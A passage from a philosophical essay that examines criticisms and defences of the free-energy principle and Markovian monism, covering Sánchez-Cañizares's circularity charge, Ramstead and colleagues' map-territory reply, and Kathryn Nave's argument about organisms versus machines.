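Sánchez-Cañizares, of the University of Navarra, argues that Markovian monism is circular, partly because the modeller separates system from environment before introducing any beliefs. He thinks this split is not fundamental, since it holds only for a limited time and a certain range of energy exchange. An ice cube in a cold drink, for instance, is a separate thing for a few minutes. The free-energy principle assumes that things are separate and describes how they behave while they last.

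The rest of the charge concerns representation. The modeller takes the internal states to represent what is outside. Representation presumably evolved in some living things, and Sánchez-Cañizares thinks a theory that relies on representation should not take it for granted. He cites the complaint that the word loses its meaning if every response to a stimulus counts as representation.

Markovian monists conclude that each system has a physical aspect and an aspect concerned with beliefs. According to Sánchez-Cañizares, they assume this duality from the start by separating inside from outside and supposing that the inside represents the outside. If so, the dual information geometry cannot explain why the duality exists.

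Sánchez-Cañizares raises a similar worry about probability. In the physical description, probabilities seem to be objective tendencies, which have a direction, because rain makes the pavement wet but a wet pavement doesn't make it rain. In the belief description, probabilities guide inference, which runs both ways, since one can also infer rain from a wet pavement. He doubts that one probability can easily play both roles. Using the same number for both is not contradictory, however. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads half the time should be 50 per cent confident of heads on the next throw. But connecting frequencies with reasonable confidence requires a principle beyond the number itself.

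Sánchez-Cañizares also asks where a real animal's prior beliefs come from. A scientist can start a calculation with random values and let it improve them, but this doesn't explain how the animal acquired its starting point. Defenders can answer that the posterior from one update becomes the prior for the next, or that each layer of a model supplies priors to the layer below. He replies that this begs the question, because the modeller built the layers in advance.

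The charge of circularity is only partly fair. Every valid deduction draws out what its premises contain, but it can still teach us something. Few people looking at three beads on springs would guess that the right-hand one moves down a slope of free energy. The derivation also does not have to assume representation. In it, "encodes" means only that a correspondence exists, and treating that correspondence as a mental aspect of the system is a further assumption.

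The circle is therefore a problem for Markovian monism but not for the mathematics, which is close to Sánchez-Cañizares's own conclusion. He defends the principle as science against Matteo Colombo and Cory Wright, who had pointed to three competing models of the brain's dopamine system as evidence that neuroscience does better without a single grand theory. He thinks unification is a proper aim of science. Scientists can take the existence of separate systems as given and use the principle to describe their stable phases, but a philosophical theory offered as foundational must resolve the circle.

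### A defence of the principle

The accusation that free-energy theorists confuse the map (their model) with the territory (the system they are modelling) received a direct answer from Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, which they revised in June 2025. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A scientist describes a whole system, inside and outside, with one joint probability distribution. This generative model is the scientist's map.
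2. If part of the system has a Markov blanket, its internal states correspond to a distribution over external states. This "recognition model" is the part's own map of its surroundings.
3. The scientist's map therefore includes something that behaves as if it had a map. The two maps are different distributions, so the scientist has not confused them.
4. Given limited knowledge, the least biased model is the distribution with the most entropy among those that fit what is known. Minimising free energy is equivalent to finding this distribution.
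5. If things model their surroundings as well as possible, a scientist who uses the free-energy principle will reproduce the models those things use.
6. The boundary is symmetrical, and the scientist is part of the surroundings. The scientist can therefore convert a model of a thing's beliefs about the outside into a model of its internal states as seen from outside, and this model is optimal too.

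Ramstead and colleagues conclude that the free-energy principle limits what any model of a physical system can be, and that a model and the system it describes are not always distinct.

The distinction between the scientist's model and the modelled thing's own model is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theory conflates the two. Bruineberg and colleagues insist on the same distinction. But to make this reply, Ramstead and colleagues weaken their claim. They say that only "an 'as if' description" is at stake and that the thing need not literally perform inference. They define inference as estimating the parameters of a probability distribution, and they think that anything coupled to something else does this. The right-hand bead performs inference by that definition, but meeting the definition doesn't show whether anything has a mind. They note that others, including Kiefer, defend more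 literal versions, but they don't rely on these. In terms of the dilemma, their use of the blanket is defensible because they draw few philosophical conclusions from it.

They say that, because the boundary is symmetrical, a thing's environment is also an agent that models the thing. They embrace this consequence, although it looked like an objection in the case of the bacterium and the pond. They describe nature as constantly inferring how best to dissipate the energy held in organised structures.

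A model can be optimal by the argument from entropy and still describe brains wrongly. If all we know about a die is that its throws average 2, the distribution with the most entropy still gives some probability to a six. But the die might be loaded so that it lands only on one or three, equally often, and the best guess from our limited knowledge would then be badly wrong. Ramstead and colleagues accept this, and say that someone can hold "an optimal map for the wrong territory".

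Like Friston, they also hold that no experiment can refute the principle, and that when a model built with it gives the wrong answer, someone has usually misapplied it. This makes the principle less useful for deciding between theories of mind, because observations could support one theory over another only if the two led to different specific models.

The claim that map and territory can merge is less convincing. At one point Ramstead and colleagues suggest identifying the territory with the generative model and the map with the recognition model. But the generative model is a probability distribution that a scientist writes down, so their critics would count it as another map. Ramstead and colleagues say elsewhere that calling a system a generative model is shorthand: the model is meant to capture all the dependencies in the system. On that reading, the system is still distinct from the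 model, and philosophers of mind want to know about the system.

Ramstead and colleagues admit that scientists can mistake a model for reality, and compare this to a hallucination. Their defence shows that people can accept the free-energy principle without making this mistake. It doesn't answer Beni's objection, because it gives no reason to think that the model's target is neutral just because the model is. It doesn't answer Sánchez-Cañizares's objection either, because Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning presupposes a partition into inside, boundary and outside, and they assume that things model their environments.

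### Do living things stay the same?

Beni's objection would apply even if the principle described living things perfectly, but Kathryn Nave argues that it doesn't describe them well. Her doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), contends that the principle treats an organism like a machine, as a set of unchanging parts that follow unchanging rules. Survival then means only, she says, that certain quantities stay stable when something disturbs them.

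Her main comparison is with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which keeps the power lines at 400 kilovolts. It monitors millions of sensors, forecasts demand and calls on reserves in advance. It also depends weakly on its own success, because its backup generators would eventually run out after a blackout. One could describe it as predicting its inputs and acting to keep them within bounds, much as a bacterium does.

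Nave thinks this description misses the most important difference between a control centre and a cell. If the control centre loses power, its transistors and copper wires remain intact, and it can start again when the power returns. A cell's enzymes and membrane are unstable, and only the cell's own activity repairs and replaces them. Without a supply of matter and energy, the cell falls apart for good. Nave thinks only something that depends on its own activity in this way can have its own existence as a goal. She says that free-energy theorists, who ignore this difference, must either treat talk of goals as a convenient fiction or accept a "mathematically-motivated animism".

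Her test is stricter than the enactivist test of autonomy, which requires that a system's processes keep one another going. The water cycle's processes also depend on one another, but few people now attribute purposes to the weather. Nave looks instead for parts that direct the flow of energy and depend on the resulting activity to keep rebuilding them. She takes this idea from the theoretical biologists Maël Montévil, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who call it closure of constraints.

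Like Di Paolo and colleagues, Nave denies that one fixed set of variables and equations could describe an organism's whole life. Her reason is that nobody can list in advance everything the organism might come to do. For example, a bacterium may pick up a gene from its surroundings and begin to digest a sugar it could not use before. A modeller can later add the new enzyme to the list of states and set its earlier amount to zero, but Nave argues that the modeller could not have known beforehand to include it.

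Sánchez-Cañizares reports that an anonymous reviewer of his paper replied to an earlier version of the stability objection. The reviewer argued that the principle needs only local stability, because a whole looks stationary relative to its parts. Sánchez-Cañizares answered with an analogy the reviewer had suggested, that the Earth is flat enough for building a skyscraper but not for planning a flight across an ocean. Small errors add up over a lifetime, and he expects them to grow sharply at critical transitions, when the relevant variables may change.

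Some parts of Nave's criticism are easier to answer than others. Replacing molecules is not in itself a problem, because the states in a model can be concentrations or tensions that stay the same as molecules come and go. The path-based version of the principle also does not require a steady state. New possibilities are harder to accommodate. A defender could treat the positions of atoms as the complete list of variables, which no new enzyme would add to, but a bacterium constantly exchanges atoms with its surroundings, so a blanket around a fixed set of atoms would soon no longer surround the bacterium.

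If Nave is right, the free-energy principle cannot explain what separates living things from machines. But her argument is about which systems have purposes of their own, and it doesn't by itself show that a bacterium feels anything.

### Useful, true or decisive?

Much of this dispute comes from treating three claims as one: that the model is useful, that it is true of real systems, and that it settles which theory of the mind is correct.

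The first claim is the safest. Bruineberg and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Thomas Parr and others, who used magnetic recordings of brain activity and eye movements to compare models of how the brain directs its gaze. The critics regard work of this kind as one of the framework's strongest applications. Beni's argument and the charge of circularity do not affect the first claim, but Nave's argument does to a limited extent, because a model with fixed variables will predict badly when an organism acquires new abilities. A model can also apply to a system without improving our understanding of it much. Manuel Baltieri, one of Bruineberg's co-authors, helped show that a steam engine and the spinning governor that controls its speed perform active inference. He and his colleagues asked what anyone could gain by describing the engine this way.

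A model can be useful without being true. Hipólito and van Es (2022), in *Enactive-Dynamic Social Cognition and Active Inference*, distinguish realists, who expect the properties of a successful model to exist in the system itself, from non-realists, who use the model without expecting this. They favour non-realism about Markov blankets, and quote a remark from the preface to Copernicus's 1543 book on the motions of the planets that hypotheses "need not be true nor even probable". This advice has limits. Astronomers later found independent evidence that the Earth moves, including small yearly shifts in the apparent positions of stars, so they could no longer treat its motion as only an aid to calculation.

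For a Markov blanket, evidence of that kind would be a measurement showing that a particular boundary in a brain makes the inside independent of the outside, at a scale where the parts really interact. The mathematical doubts about how many systems meet the conditions apply here, although *On Bayesian mechanics* replies that essentially all physical systems have blankets. Nave's criticism also applies. The boundary also depends on the modeller's choices, unless the same one turns up under different reasonable choices. The model could be true of a population of neurons for a few seconds and false of an embryo over a month.

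Beni's argument, the charge of circularity and the dilemma about extra premises apply to the third claim, and would still apply if every measurement supported the model. Suppose neuroscientists found an exact blanket around a network in the visual cortex and showed that its internal states encoded the right beliefs about what a person was looking at. Physicalists, property dualists and neutral monists could all accept these findings without changing a number in the model.

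Choosing between these views would require a premise that connects some quantity in the model with experience. Solms's link between precision and feeling is such a premise, and so is Kiefer's identity between the two free energies. Unlike the equations alone, both premises have consequences that researchers can look for in brains.
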